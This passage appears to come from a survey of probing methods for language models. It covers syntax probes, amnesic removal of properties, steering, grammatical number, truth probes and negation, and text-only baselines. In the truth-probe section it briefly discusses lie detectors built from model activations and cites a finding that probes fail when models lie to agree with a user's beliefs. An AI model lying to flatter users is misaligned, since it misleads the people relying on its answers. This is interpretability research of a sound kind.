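No single design removes every cue, as a comparison with the swapped nouns shows:

| Design | Stays the same | Changes | Cues that remain |
|---|---|---|---|
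| Swapped subject and object | All the words | Which noun comes first | Side of the verb, new neighbours |
| Made-up words | Tree, word order, words such as "the" | Most nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs | Nearness, word endings, common tree shapes |
| Passive and reversal | The two nouns and the main verb | Structure or roles | Noun order combined with "by" |
| Adverbs before the verb | Subject, verb and the link between them | Distance | Familiar words, only one possible subject |
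| Nested clauses | The vocabulary | Distance, depth in the tree, number of nouns | Familiar words, singular and plural forms |

Replacing real words with made-up ones keeps the word order the same, so a probe that only linked neighbouring words would score the same on both versions and seem to pass the test perfectly. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell therefore needed the baseline that links adjacent words. Nested clauses make the distance between words a misleading guide to sentence structure, but they use ordinary nouns and verbs, whose vectors already show which words could be subjects.

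Researchers could combine the two designs in sentences such as "The florb by the spands glinches", where the noun nearest the verb is not its subject and neither noun is familiar. The singular verb would still show that "florb" is the subject, so they would also need versions in which both nouns are singular. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell recommend training probes on controlled sentences as well as testing on them, as do Diego-Simón and colleagues.

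## Whether the model uses what the probe reads

Controlled sentences can show that a probe detects sentence structure, but not that the model uses that structure to predict words. To test whether it does, some researchers compare probe scores with behaviour, for example by checking whether models whose syntax is easier for a probe to read make fewer grammatical mistakes. Others change the vectors the probe reads and see whether the model's predictions change.

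### Properties that a task doesn't need

A network can retain a property it has no use for. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, showed this with natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or neither. They trained small networks on sentence pairs whose main verbs were all in the past tense. Because tense never varied, it couldn't help with the task. They then froze the networks and trained probes to distinguish past-tense sentences from present-tense ones.

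The probes did almost as well as probes on networks trained on the same amount of ordinary data. For one recurrent network, the probe scored 78.4%, compared with 80.4% after training on ordinary data, where guessing gives 50%. The results were similar when every subject, or every object, in the training pairs was singular. The probes were tested on sentences whose verbs and nouns were absent from their training data, so memorising words can't explain their success.

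Much of the information came from the GloVe word embeddings the networks started with, which already reflect tense. When another recurrent network started with random embeddings instead, probe accuracy for tense fell from 82.5% to 61.4%. This was still above chance, and accuracy was about the same whether or not tense varied in training.

One weakness is that software selected the training pairs, and its tense labels matched an existing set of labels only 89% of the time, so the training data probably included some present-tense sentences. A second experiment avoids this problem by having the networks judge whether two strings of letters began with the same letter. The researchers inserted an irrelevant "c" into half of the strings at random. Probes still detected the "c" well above chance, though less accurately when the network's vectors were smaller.

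Ravichander and colleagues didn't test transformers, but unused information is at least as likely to remain in a transformer, because it stays in the running sum unless a later layer removes it.

### Probe scores and grammatical judgments

If probes find the syntax that models use, a model with a higher probe score should make better grammatical judgments. *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (Agarwal, Jian and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 32 models with up to 8 billion weights, including versions of GPT-2, RoBERTa, Pythia and Llama 3.

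They measured grammatical judgment with BLiMP, a benchmark of 67 test sets covering 13 phenomena in English. Each set has 1,000 pairs of sentences, such as "The prints of every vase aggravate Nina" and the same sentence with "aggravates". A model gets a pair right if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability.

For each model, they trained three syntax probes on newspaper text: the structural probe, a variant that rotates the vector and then rescales its entries, and a head-word probe that predicts which word each word attaches to. Before training the probes, they subtracted each token's layer-0 vector from its later vectors to reduce the influence of the word itself. The subtraction removes the original embedding but not what the layers computed from it.

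A model with generally better vectors might do well on both the probe and BLiMP, even if syntax had nothing to do with it. Agarwal and colleagues therefore added a control probe that predicts how similar two words with the same part of speech are, as measured by their GloVe embeddings. They then fitted a straight line through the 32 models:

BLiMP accuracy = constant + slope × probe score + error

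| Probe | Slope | p-value | Variation in BLiMP explained (adjusted) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural | 0.133 | 0.117 | 4.9% |
| Rotated variant | 0.127 | 0.157 | 3.5% |
| Head-word | 0.000 | 0.998 | None |

A slope of 0.133 means a model with a structural probe score 10 points higher tends to score 1.3 points higher on BLiMP. The p-value of 0.117 means a relationship at least this strong would appear about 12% of the time if the two scores were unrelated. Adding the control probe to the equation reduced the slope to 0.109 and raised the p-value to 0.214.

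Only one of the 13 phenomena showed a significant relationship: anaphor agreement, which requires words such as "himself" to match the noun they refer to. After correction for testing 13 phenomena, the p-value was 0.019 for the structural probe and 0.002 for the rotated variant. The head-word probe showed no such relationship. Subject–verb agreement showed none either, though it seems to depend on sentence structure at least as much as anaphor agreement does.

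Agarwal and colleagues doubt the anaphor result because their control probe, which reads word similarity, produced an equally striking one. It predicted how well models handle irregular forms (p = 0.009), although word similarity has no obvious connection with choosing between "broke" and "broken". If an unrelated probe can predict one phenomenon in 13, a syntax probe's single success isn't strong evidence that syntax is responsible. But this is an argument from analogy, because the control probe didn't predict anaphor agreement itself. Including it in the equation also left the structural probe's slope almost unchanged.

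### Finding the link and judging the pair

An overall tree score might not show whether the probe found the specific link needed for a grammatical judgement. To choose between "aggravate" and "aggravates", for example, a model needs to connect the verb with "prints" and not with "vase". Agarwal and colleagues therefore used four difficult test sets, two on subject–verb agreement and two on questions in which a word such as "what" belongs to a later verb. For each sentence, they checked whether the probe's tree contained the critical link and whether the model judged the pair correctly.

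In three of the four sets, the two results matched only 40–60% of the time for most models. This sounds like no relationship at all, but the match rate also depends on how often each result is correct. If the probe finds the link in a share p of the sentences and the model judges a share q of the pairs correctly, then:

match rate if the two are unrelated = p × q + (1 − p) × (1 − q)

highest possible match rate = 1 − the difference between p and q

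Suppose the probe finds 90% of the links and the model gets 50% of the pairs right. If the two results were unrelated, they would match 50% of the time, and the highest possible match rate is 60%. A match rate of 40–60% shows that whether the probe finds the link poorly predicts whether the model gets the pair right, but it doesn't show that the two are independent.

Finding the link may also not be enough, because the model must still detect that "prints" is plural and pass this on to the position where it predicts the verb. Whole-tree scores were little better at predicting which pairs a given model judged correctly. Only eight of the 67 test sets had at least five models with reliably higher tree scores on the pairs they judged correctly.

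### What a missing correlation can show

With only 32 models, the overall result is imprecise. The structural probe's slope and p-value imply a 95% confidence interval for the slope of roughly −0.04 to 0.30. A tree score 10 points higher could go with a BLiMP score anywhere from about 0.4 points lower to 3 points higher. This rules out a strong relationship but not a modest one. The models also aren't fully independent, because GPT-2, Pythia and T5 each contribute four sizes.

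The models are also too similar for a sensitive test. All of them scored high on BLiMP, and Agarwal and colleagues note that the scores varied too little for the head-word probe to predict anything. If nearly all the models have learned enough syntax for most of the test, the remaining differences may come from vocabulary or training text. Including versions saved early in training would widen the range of scores.

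Another limitation is the choice of layer. For each model, the researchers used the layer where the probe did best on newspaper text, usually in the first half of the network. If the model determines the verb's form using vectors from a different layer, the comparison would miss the relevant information.

Finally, the correlation across models can't show that any one model ignores its syntactic information, because it could be zero even if all 32 relied on that information to the same degree. The study is still good evidence against ranking models' grammatical ability by their tree scores. *Derivational Probing* instead compared successes and failures within single models, though BERT made too few mistakes for a firm conclusion.

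### Erasing a property from the vectors

A more direct test is to remove the property and find out what the model can no longer do. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, did this with the smaller BERT. Their procedure has six steps:

1. Collect vectors for many tokens (here 100,000), each labelled with a property such as part of speech.
2. Train a linear probe to predict the label.
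3. Remove from every vector the directions that the probe relies on.
4. Train a new probe on the altered vectors and remove its directions too. Continue until a new probe does no better than always giving the most common label.
5. Pass the altered vectors to the rest of the model and measure how often it predicts the right word.
6. Repeat step 5 after removing the same number of random directions from the original vectors.

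To remove one direction, subtract the part of the vector that lies along it:

h′ = h − (w · h) w

Here h is the token vector and w is the direction, scaled to length 1. If h is (3, 4) and w is (1, 0), then h′ is (0, 4). A probe that used only the first entry now gets 0 for every token.

Step 6 is necessary because any large change to the vectors is likely to harm the model. There is evidence that the model uses the property only if removing it does more harm than removing random directions.

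The table gives results for BERT's final layer when the word to be predicted was hidden. Before any removal, BERT correctly predicted 57–58% of these words.

| Property | Directions removed | Probe accuracy before removal | Words predicted, property removed | Words predicted, random directions removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 820 | 71.2% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 675 | 78.3% | 6.0% | 24.7% |
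| Part of speech, 12 tags | 240 | 84.4% | 33.3% | 54.6% |
| Named entity | 95 | 90.7% | 48.4% | 56.9% |
| Start of a phrase | 35 | 85.5% | 56.9% | 57.5% |
| End of a phrase | 52 | 83.2% | 56.2% | 57.3% |

The clearest result came from removing information about the 12 parts of speech, which lowered BERT's accuracy by over 23 percentage points. Removing random directions lowered it by about 2. Accuracy fell most on grammatical words. It dropped from 82% to 17% on determiners such as "the", but only from 43% to 34% on nouns. In some sentences BERT now predicted "rotate" in place of "and". BERT evidently uses part of speech to predict what sort of word belongs in a gap.

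Probes can read phrase boundaries as easily as parts of speech, but removing the information about phrase boundaries hardly affected BERT's performance. When the words were visible to BERT, it did slightly better without this information. Across all six properties in that version, probe accuracy did not clearly correlate with how much removal hurt performance, though six is a very small sample.

Dependency labels are the property closest to grammatical role, but the method removes too much information to test them well. When the words were masked, the procedure's count of removed directions reached 820. The vectors have only 768 entries, so it had erased everything, as did random removal. When the words were visible, it removed 738 directions, leaving 30. BERT then predicted 7% of the words, compared with 12% after random removal. Elazar and colleagues conclude that dependency information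 matters for word prediction, but this small gap is weak support because both removals nearly destroyed the model.

They also checked whether the removal had erased other information, by giving the model the correct labels again and retraining its final step. Accuracy recovered fully for the 12 parts of speech. It reached only 20% for dependency labels with hidden words, so in that case the procedure had removed much more than the labels.

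*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) compared this removal procedure with two more precise ones. In two of the paper's three cases, random removal harmed the model more than the original procedure did, which by the standard of amnesic probing means there is no evidence that the model uses the information. This didn't happen with either newer procedure. A negative result from amnesic probing may therefore be due to imprecise removal.

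### Where removal does the most harm

Elazar and colleagues also removed properties from earlier layers and let the remaining layers run as usual. When words were hidden, removing part of speech reduced the model's accuracy most around layer 3 and at layer 12, although probes read part of speech accurately only towards the last layers. When words were visible, probes read it with over 80% accuracy at every layer, but removing it had by far the largest effect at layer 11, where the model's accuracy fell by 41 points.

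These results don't fit neatly with the pipeline that Tenney and colleagues proposed, in which part of speech belongs to the early layers. But a small effect at an early layer doesn't show that the model had no use for the property there, because the information can return in later layers. In the tests with visible words, after the researchers erased part of speech from one of the first seven layers, probes on later layers recovered most of their accuracy. The procedure removes only what a linear probe can detect, so later layers may have reconstructed the tag from what was left, perhaps from the word's identity.

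### Why one direction isn't enough

Removing hundreds of directions damages the model, so many researchers remove only the single direction that their probe found. They conclude that the model needed the property if its accuracy drops, and didn't need it otherwise. Jiang (2026) argues in *Refit the Probe* that neither conclusion follows, because the property usually remains after that direction is removed.

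His example needs only two numbers. Suppose a vector stores the same value y twice:

h = (y, y)

Suppose a representation stores y twice, as (y, y), and a probe happens to use the first entry. A researcher removes that entry, leaving (0, y). The old probe fails, but a new one can read y perfectly from the second entry. If the model also used the first entry, its accuracy collapses even though y is still available. If it used the second, its accuracy stays the same even though the model depends on y.

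The same thing happened in trained networks. Jiang studied small transformers and recurrent networks that track a simple property of a string, such as whether it contains an odd number of 1s so far or how deeply its brackets are nested. After he removed the probe's direction, a new probe at the same layer was about as accurate as the original. In one network, the original probe's accuracy was 98.7% and the new probe's was 98.8%.

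He then removed directions repeatedly, as in amnesic probing. On two of his three tasks, the networks had lost at most 5% of their accuracy when he removed one direction. When he removed up to 100 of 128 directions, they lost 78–98% of their advantage over guessing in nine of ten combinations of task and network, compared with at most 4% when he removed random directions. These networks depended heavily on information that had seemed unnecessary when he removed only one direction.

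A linear probe can fail even when the network still has the information. In one training run, Jiang removed 23 directions, after which a new linear probe performed almost at chance, but the network still solved the task. It may have stored the quantity in a form that no linear probe could detect.

Jiang also compared depths in larger models fine-tuned on these tasks. For bracket nesting, the probe on Pythia-160M was nearly perfect at the last of 12 layers, but removing its direction did the most harm at the eighth, where accuracy fell by 30 points on average. In Pythia-410M, probe accuracy peaked at layer 23 of 24, and the harm from removal peaked at layer 10. Because only one direction was removed at a time, these comparisons show where losing a single direction does the most harm, but not where the model relies on the information most. They still make it risky to assume that the layer with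 the best probe is the one the model relies on.

After removing a direction, Jiang trains a new probe before interpreting the model's accuracy. This check is easy to run and would work just as well for grammatical role, though none of his tasks involves ordinary sentences.

### What drives a probe's score

Researchers can also trace a probe's score back to the computations that produced it. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) did this in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* for probes that detect toxicity, sentiment, reasoning and truthfulness. They replaced the MLPs of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B with approximations made of sparse features, only a few of which are active at a time. They could then identify which features raised the probe's score on a given text and, separately, which raised the probability of the model's next token.

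The toxicity probe relied largely on individual words, even though toxicity is far more abstract than grammatical role. Two features in the first layer carried most of the signal that could be traced to particular features. One responds to insults about a person's mental capacity, the other to strong swear words and slurs. The training data were meant to separate toxic intent from such keywords, yet the first-layer features already predicted much of the probe's score.

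Palit and colleagues then removed different groups of features. These are the results for toxicity in Gemma:

| Features removed | Average probe score | Texts where the next token changed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 102.5 | – |
| Those that affect only the probe | 41.3 | 0% |
| Those that affect only the next token | 101.8 | 100% |
| Those that affect both | 36.5 | 38% |

They conclude that the model detects a concept and chooses its next word through separate mechanisms. The second and third rows support this, but those rows leave out every feature that the two mechanisms share. Removing the shared features lowered the probe's score the most and changed the next token in over a third of the texts. For truthfulness in Gemma, removing only the probe's own features changed the next token in 25% of texts. Checking only the next token is also a narrow test, since a model could use its detection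 of toxicity much later in its reply.

### Steering that only the probe can detect

Researchers can also try to switch a property instead of removing it, as Li and Subramani did with inflection. They took the difference between the average vector for past-tense forms and the average vector for "-ing" forms. They added a multiple of this difference to the vector for a word such as "jumped", then checked whether their linear probe now classified it as an "-ing" form. In most models the classification usually changed, and they describe inflection as "highly steerable".

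But the probe's answer was almost bound to change. For a linear probe, the new score is:

new score = w · (h + λv) = w · h + λ (w · v)

Here w is the probe's weights for "-ing" minus its weights for the past tense, v is the difference between the averages, and λ is the strength of the change. Any probe that can tell the two forms apart gives "-ing" forms a higher score on average, so w · v is positive. A large enough λ therefore flips every answer the probe gives, whatever the model does with the vector. Li and Subramani highlight a strength of 5, which makes the change five times the difference between the averages.

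Steering was less effective in the middle layers of models that compress their vectors there, although probe accuracy stayed high. DeBERTa-v3-Large showed a sudden drop about 75% of the way up its layers. These differences show how the vectors are arranged relative to the probe. To find out whether the model uses inflection, researchers would have to pass the altered vector through the remaining layers and compare the words the model predicts.

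### Changing the number of a noun

Several studies have run this fuller test on grammatical number. Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026), in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, decomposed the vectors of Pythia-70M into sparse features and looked for those that affect which verb the model predicts after phrases such as "the men in the park". When they removed the plural features from the vector for a plural subject, the model predicted singular verbs such as "is" instead of "are". They found similar results in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B.

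The features ranged from lexical to structural. Some marked a plural noun, some the plural subject of the main clause, and some an upcoming plural verb. Singular features had less influence on the verb, which suggests that the model treats singular as the default and marks only the plural.

Altering some of the features on plural nouns had no effect on the verb. A probe could use such a feature to identify plurals, even though the model doesn't need it for agreement. Hanna, Zamparelli and Mareček (2023), in *The Functional Relevance of Probed Information*, similarly found that probing metrics couldn't identify which words' vectors contained the number information that the model used. *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (2022) addresses this problem by looking specifically for "functional encodings", the ones a model uses to solve the task.

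One way to find them is to start from the model's output instead of from labels. *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) does this in six models, from GPT-2 Small to a version of Qwen2.5 with 32 billion weights. At each layer, it looks for a direction in the last token's vector that influences the choice between singular and plural verbs, then removes that direction. It selects the layer where the removal most often flips the choice. A probing study would have selected the layer with the most accurate probe, which may be a different layer.

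If the noun nearest the verb always had the same number as the subject, a model could choose the right verb form by matching that noun. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026), which traces subject-verb agreement in Pythia-1B and ten training runs of Pythia-410M, avoids this by placing a phrase with a second noun between the subject and the verb and balancing singular and plural for both nouns. Its paired sentences differ only in the number of the subject, so any change in the model's choice of verb must come from the subject.

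Grammatical role is harder to test in this way, because changing roles has to involve two nouns. *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?* found attention heads in BERT that track the doer, but reading the role from a head doesn't show that BERT uses it either. An experiment could take "the men in the park" and move whatever marks the subject in the model from "men" to "park", without changing either noun's number. If the model uses that mark to choose the verb, the model should switch from "are" to "is".

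## Word-level cues in probes for truth, relations and requests

Researchers also train probes to detect whether a statement is true, how two things are related, or what a user's request requires. Individual words can predict these properties too, so a probe can rely on those words alone, much like one that labels every "onion" an object. Truth is a good test case because adding "not" to a statement reverses its truth but leaves nearly all its words the same.

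### Truth probes and the word "not"

A truth probe usually takes as its input the vector for one of a statement's last tokens, which in a left-to-right model can contain information about the whole statement. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) trained MLP probes on late layers of LLaMA 30B, using true and false statements about topics such as animals and cities. Last-layer probes scored 82.6% on scientific facts, a topic absent from their training data, but did worse than guessing, at 40.8%, on negated facts such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun".

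A probe that ignored negation would have scored about 17%, since it would get the negated version wrong whenever it got the original right. So the probes had learned something about negation, but not nearly enough. Levinstein and Herrmann then added the original facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data. Accuracy on the negated facts was still only 53–60%, depending on the layer. They concluded that the probes had probably learned a feature other than truth that correlates with truth in the training statements.

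Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, suggest that a truth probe might be detecting "close association". Paris and France are closely associated in both "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Paris is not in France", but only the first sentence is true. A probe trained only on affirmative statements can't distinguish association from truth. In Llama 2 13B, they found that the directions separating true from false statements were opposite for affirmative and negated sentences in early layers, roughly at right angles further up, and aligned in later layers.

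Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explain the failure with two directions, one for truth in general and one whose meaning depends on whether the statement is negated. In simplified form:

truth-related part of the vector = t × G + t × p × P

Here t is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, p is +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one, and G and P are the two directions. For statements about cities, t × p is +1 whenever the city is in the named country, with or without "not". P therefore behaves exactly as a direction for close association between city and country would.

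A probe that takes the difference between the average true and average false affirmative statement learns the direction G + P. For negated statements the corresponding difference is G − P, so the probe's success on them depends on:

(G + P) · (G − P) = |G|² − |P|²

The probe reverses the labels of negated statements if P is longer than G, performs at chance if the two are equally long, and labels the statements correctly if G is longer. Training on equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements cancels P and leaves G.

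Bürger and colleagues built a lie detector on this idea. It classified simple statements with 94% accuracy and detected lies in more realistic scenarios with 95% accuracy, compared with 79% for ordinary logistic regression. In an online summary of *Truth is Universal*, Bürger accepts that G might be a combination of other features, which might not vary together on different kinds of text.

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, probed every layer of four models, including the 32-layer Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They measured AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a random true statement above a random false one. From layer 4, probes trained on affirmative statements about cities were nearly perfect on new affirmative statements. On negated statements, their AUROC in layers 4 to 10 was close to 0, which means they scored the false statement higher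 in almost every pair. By the middle layers, the probes could tell true from false in both affirmative and negated statements.

The two directions change with depth as we would expect from the formula. At layer 7, P accounted for about 38% of the truth-related variation and G for about 10%. At layer 12, the layer Bürger and colleagues had studied, each accounted for about 33%, and by the middle layers G dominated. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-direction picture describes a stage of processing rather than a fixed property of the model. Nouns in unexpected roles show the same progression, with probes on BERT's early layers tending to predict the word's usual role.

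### Depth alone isn't enough

Poulis and colleagues tested only models trained to follow instructions. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, compared six base models with versions trained this way. Laubrock measured the separation between true and false statements in standard deviations, called d′. A d′ of 0 means no separation, and a negative value means the order is reversed. The highest possible value for the negated statements was 4.54.

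These are the results on negated statements for the two models in which Laubrock traced the change most closely:

| Model | Probe trained on simple statements | Model's own answers |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B, base | −1.28 | 0.80 |
| OLMo 2 7B, fine-tuned | 0.69 | 3.36 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B, base | −1.43 | −0.88 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B, fine-tuned | 3.05 | 4.54 |

In both base models, the probe scored negated statements as though "not" were absent. Fine-tuning on example dialogues corrected the direction, though only weakly in OLMo 2. Training can therefore determine whether a truth probe works on negated statements. The Qwen3 and OLMo 3 base models didn't need this correction because they already answered the negated statements perfectly.

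Probes trained on the negated statements themselves scored 4.54 in all six base models. Laubrock takes this as evidence that the models had combined the fact with the negation, even where their answers were wrong. But every statement in that set is negated, so a probe could succeed by detecting association and labelling associated pairs "false", even if the model had not combined the two. A mixture of affirmative and negated statements would be a better test.

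Laubrock also copied vectors from the fine-tuned OLMo 2 into the base model while it processed negated statements. Copying only the vectors for the statement's own tokens at layer 12 produced 82% of the improvement in the answers. Fine-tuning had evidently changed how this model encodes a negated statement, as well as how it answers. In Apertus, the same procedure produced at most 23% of the improvement, and most of the change was in the tokens after the statement.

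A probe that handles "not" may still fail on other kinds of statements. Poulis and colleagues' probes generalized from single facts to negations and to pairs of facts joined by "and", but not to statements about how many of five listed cities are in Germany. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports an AUROC of about 0.55 when models lied to agree with a user's beliefs, although the same kind of probe did well across five types of truth. A probe fitted to all the types of data also worked on these lies. Narrow training data can make a probe fail even when a more general direction exists.

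### How much the wording predicts

Negation is one way to separate words from truth. A more general way is to train a classifier on the text alone, without a language model, and compare its score with the probe's. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, did this for several well-known probing results. For truth, the text-only classifier used counts of short sequences of words and characters.

This classifier did little better than chance on most of Marks and Tegmark's datasets, but it scored 99% on statements such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four". Few numbers in such a dataset are larger than ninety-five, so a statement ending in "than ninety-five" is usually false. A truth probe trained and tested on these statements could score just as well by recognising number words.

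Testing on a different dataset removes many such cues. Garg compared the text-only classifier with Marks and Tegmark's published probes on two sizes of Llama 2:

| Training statements | Test statements | Text only | Probe, 13B | Probe, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | Spanish–English translations | 49% | 97% | 97% |
| Cities, with and without "not" | Translations with "not" | 50% | 96% | 99% |
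| Cities without "not" | Cities with "not" | 35% | 75% | 37% |
| "Larger than" | "Smaller than" | 0% | 7% | 55% |

The first two rows are strong evidence that a probe can detect more than wording. A probe trained on number comparisons was right 97% of the time about what Spanish words mean, even though number words give no clue to whether a Spanish word means "giraffe". In both rows, the training data included opposites, which prevented the probe from relying on a cue that works in only one direction.

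The last two rows show results without the opposites. "Than ninety-five" usually makes a "larger than" statement false and a "smaller than" statement true, so the text-only classifier got every test statement wrong. The 13B probe did almost as badly. The 70B probe did better than the 13B probe on numbers but worse on negated cities, so model size had no consistent effect.

Garg also expresses a probe's score as a share of the possible improvement over the text:

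share of possible improvement = (probe score − text-only score) ÷ (best possible score − text-only score)

An earlier study used probes on Llama 2 to predict the coordinates of places from their names. For places around the world, spelling alone explained 61% of the variation and the probe on the 70B model explained 91%, which is 77% of the possible improvement over spelling ((91 − 61) ÷ (100 − 61)). For places in New York City, spelling explained 33% and the probes 22–36%, so the probes' scores are not evidence that the models contain a map of the city. Many of the New York names include a borough or a number that helps locate the place.

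The results were also inconclusive for probes that read a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from a conversation. The probes scored 94–98%, while predictions from wording alone scored 92–98%. GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat had written the conversations by playing users with those attributes, so the text contained many clues to them. Garg concludes that the scores neither establish nor rule out that the model represents the user.

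This baseline is easy to compute because it needs only the published texts and labels. But a probe that scores no higher than the text-only classifier may still be right on different examples, and conditional probing can show whether it is.

### Requests with misleading wording

Choo, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structured but Silent*, combined text-only baselines with test items written to mislead them. They studied what a request requires from an AI system that can use tools, and labelled each request on three points:

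- **Source:** whether it needs information from outside the prompt and the model's own knowledge.
- **Transformation:** whether it needs processing, such as arithmetic or a comparison.
- **World Effect:** whether it asks for a change, such as making a booking.

They trained linear probes on 1,600 requests, split equally among all eight combinations. The probes read the vector for the last token of the prompt, before the model began its reply. For each property, they used the layer that did best on a separate set of ordinary requests.

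The misleading test had 220 requests, each with wording that suggests the wrong answer for one property. In one, a report titled "Current Stock" lists 44 cables, and the user asks how many it lists. The title suggests that answering requires looking up live stock levels, but the request already contains the answer. GPT-5 wrote the candidate requests. Claude Sonnet 5 labelled them without seeing the intended labels and checked that they were natural and unambiguous.

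There were three baselines. The bag-of-words classifier used single words and word pairs, the n-gram classifier added short character sequences, and the third used sentence embeddings from E5, a separate neural network. The first three columns give accuracy on the property that the wording was meant to obscure, and the last requires all three properties to be right:

| Method | Source | Transformation | World Effect | All three |
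|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 61.04% | 44.29% | 79.45% | 38.64% |
| N-grams | 64.94% | 44.29% | 76.71% | 35.91% |
| Sentence embeddings | 55.84% | 55.71% | 75.34% | 37.27% |
| Probe on Llama 3.1 8B | 72.73% | 67.14% | 97.26% | 60.45% |

Across all 220 misleadingly worded requests, the probes identified the obscured property correctly 79.09% of the time, compared with about 62% for each baseline. On ordinary requests, they got all three properties right 94.02% of the time, compared with 85.98% for the best baseline. The probes' larger lead on misleading requests is good evidence that they detect something the baselines miss. Results for three other models were similar.

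But the probes' own accuracy on all three properties taken together fell by more than 33 points. Most of the loss was in Source and Transformation, where accuracy had been above 97% on ordinary requests. Accuracy on World Effect barely changed, perhaps partly because Choo and colleagues defined it by the literal verbs in the request, so "find a hotel" doesn't count as a change even if the user plans to book one. A probe could do well on World Effect by recognising which verb is the command, without working out what the user wants.

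The choice of layer may also matter. The Transformation probe, from layer 7 of 32, did worst on misleading requests, and the World Effect probe, from layer 16, did best. Three probes, each for a different property, can't establish a trend with depth. Still, choosing layers by probe accuracy on ordinary requests may favour layers where word cues are easy to read. Testing every layer on the misleading requests would show whether a later one handles them better.

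### Tracing a relation probe's decision to words

Another approach is to examine which words contributed to a probe's output, as Popovič and Färber (2026) did in *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*. They studied relations such as "crosses", which can hold between a bridge and a river. They had models fill in missing names in a text and probed the models just before they generated the second name. They trained linear probes to distinguish 16 relations, using five examples of each.

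The probes' inputs were the outputs of individual attention heads. Each output is a weighted sum over tokens, so the evidence for a relation splits exactly into contributions from each token:

TokenScore of a token = sum over the probe's inputs of (weight × the part of the input that came from that token)

The weight is the probe's weight for the chosen relation minus a weighted average of its weights for the other relations. When the probe correctly predicted "crosses", high-scoring words included "crosses", which states the relation, and "bridge", which only tends to occur with it.

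Popovič and Färber measured the probes' reliance on such cues by identifying the words most typical of each relation in the training examples and comparing them with the TokenScores. In four models with 1 to 8 billion weights, the average correlation was only about 0.1. Just under half of the evidence for the chosen relation came from typical words. Between 5.3% and 7.7% of the probes' errors were closely aligned with word cues. They conclude that such cues are not the main basis for the probes' decisions.

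The 5.3–7.7% figure is conservative because an error counted only if the correlation was at least 0.30 and at least half of the favourable evidence came from typical words. A probe that relied entirely on "bridge" could fall below the correlation threshold, because the correlation depends on the ranking of every token in the text, including dozens that hardly matter. With only five training examples per relation, the list of typical words may also omit words that the probe treats as similar. The figure also covers only errors, although a shortcut usually gives the right answer.

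Close alignment doesn't prove a shortcut either. "Crosses" is typical of its relation because it states it, and a probe should respond to it.

The studies of truth, requests and relations all compare a probe with a baseline computed from the text alone. The truth and request studies also use test items whose wording suggests a different answer from their meaning, while Popovič and Färber looked for word cues in errors on ordinary sentences. They could test the shortcut more directly with sentences that mention a bridge and a river but state a different relation, such as a bridge being named after a river.
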